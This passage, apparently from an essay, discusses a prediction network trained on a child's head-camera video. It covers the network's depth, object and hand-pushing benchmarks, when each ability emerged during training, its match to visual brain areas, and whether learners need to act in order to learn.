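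A network trained on 132 hours of video from one child, aged 9 to 30 months, did about as well on most of the tasks as one trained on video from many children. This held even when training went through the video only once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within short stretches such as a day.

Whether prediction yields a useful model of a scene depends partly on what the learner has to predict and from what. When Aw and colleagues trained the same network on the same recordings but hid 90% of both frames, its accuracy on depth fell from 94.2% to 71.8%. The orbit networks that Liu and colleagues trained were similarly sensitive to their input.

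The network also doesn't estimate depth or outline objects by itself. The researchers wrote a procedure for each task, including the white dot and the fixed corners. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given infants similar procedures, with experience supplying the rest. On this view, a child needs less innate knowledge than Spelke proposes, but still starts with more than a general ability to predict.

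### What a hand can move

To test physical predictions, Aw and colleagues made a benchmark of 100 pairs of pictures in which a hand moves one or two objects on a table. The network receives the first picture, a patch showing where the hand ends up, and some unchanged patches of background, and predicts the rest of the second picture. Depending on the pair, an object should move as a whole, fall when the hand takes away its support, travel with the object beneath it, push a second object when pushed, or stay put because it is separate from the object being moved.

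A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second picture than to the first. The networks trained on BabyView scored between 94% and 99%, depending on their size and on how the researchers measured closeness. The standard V-JEPA 2, a newer version of the network that Garrido and colleagues tested, scored 96%, but only 37% when it learned from BabyView. (Its score compares internal representations instead of pixels, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.)

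The pass mark is low, since a prediction can pass by showing a blurred object in roughly the right place. A finer measure is the percentage of the difference between the first and second pictures that the prediction accounts for. The larger network scored 93% when a single object moved as a whole, but only 74% when one object rode on another.

The benchmark doesn't test object permanence, because the network works with only two frames and has no memory of earlier ones. For the same reason, it couldn't be tested with Baillargeon's experiment with the screen and the box. The benchmark doesn't test mass either, because a hand can push a brick as easily as a paper cup. Aw and colleagues tried 12 scenes without a hand and found that the larger network moved light objects when heavy ones struck them, but not heavy objects when light ones did. They judged the results by eye and call the finding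 preliminary.

Within those limits, the network predicts the results of an action, as LeCun thinks an intelligent system must. It learned to do this without acting, from recordings of hands pushing, lifting and dropping things. Text also describes the results of other people's actions, but video shows details such as how far a cup slid.

### Stages of learning, and the brain

Aw and colleagues also checked how early in training each ability appeared. The smaller network had made 80% of its eventual improvement on depth after 4.6% of its training, on physical predictions after 8.7%, on motion after 17.4% and on outlining objects after 69.8%. The full training amounted to about 95 days of a child's waking experience, so the network reached the 80% mark on depth after the equivalent of four or five days.

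Aw and colleagues warn that this order depends on how hard each test is and how quickly its score reaches a ceiling. Nobody has given matching tests to children, so the model's order can't yet be reliably compared with the order in which infants develop. For now the figures are predictions for developmental psychologists to check.

To compare the network with the brain, the researchers used weighted sums of its activations to predict how visual areas in people and macaques respond to pictures. Early layers were enough to predict the areas that process vision first, while later areas needed deeper layers. During training, the network also came to match the first areas sooner than the later ones.

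The match between layers and brain areas is weak evidence of a childlike world model, because every network in the comparison had it, including networks trained on ordinary internet video. In the higher visual areas, the smaller network trained on BabyView had an average score of 0.97, and V-JEPA 2 trained on the same recordings had 0.96, even though V-JEPA 2 did worse than chance on the hand-and-object test. Scores this close are not much help in judging whether a network understands pushing.

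### Whose choices the camera records

Video from a child's head camera shows the results of the child's choices, such as turning towards a noise or crawling over to a cup, picking it up and dropping it. A network trained on the video makes none of these choices, so it is in much the same position as the passenger kittens in Held and Hein's carousel.

The kittens that were carried did badly on the visual cliff, while the network of Aw and colleagues does well at judging depth. The cliff tests whether an animal uses depth to guide its movements, whereas the network only judges depth. Its success still counts against the claim that a learner has to act to learn about depth, objects and simple pushes. It doesn't refute the claim, because a child had to act to produce the recordings, and her choices may have filled them with informative views.

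One comparison hints that children's choices add little, at least for a network of this design. Aw and colleagues also trained the network on about 670 hours of internet clips. Training on BabyView achieved most of the performance of training on those clips, but didn't surpass it. If children's choices made their recordings especially good to learn from, we might have expected the larger, child-led dataset to give better results. But the internet clips are much more varied, and the people who filmed them also chose where to point the camera. A fairer test would compare the children's recordings with footage from the same homes and hours that didn't follow the child's attention.

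The network also can't act on its own errors, as infants do when they bang a toy that seemed to pass through a wall. It gets the same next pair of frames whether or not it predicted the last pair correctly. Aw and colleagues suggest training a network to choose its own interventions and comparing its choices with the head and hand movements in BabyView. The recordings also include motion-sensor readings, so researchers could give a network the child's head movements along with the pictures. That would begin to test the proposal by Su and colleagues, though the child would still decide where to look.
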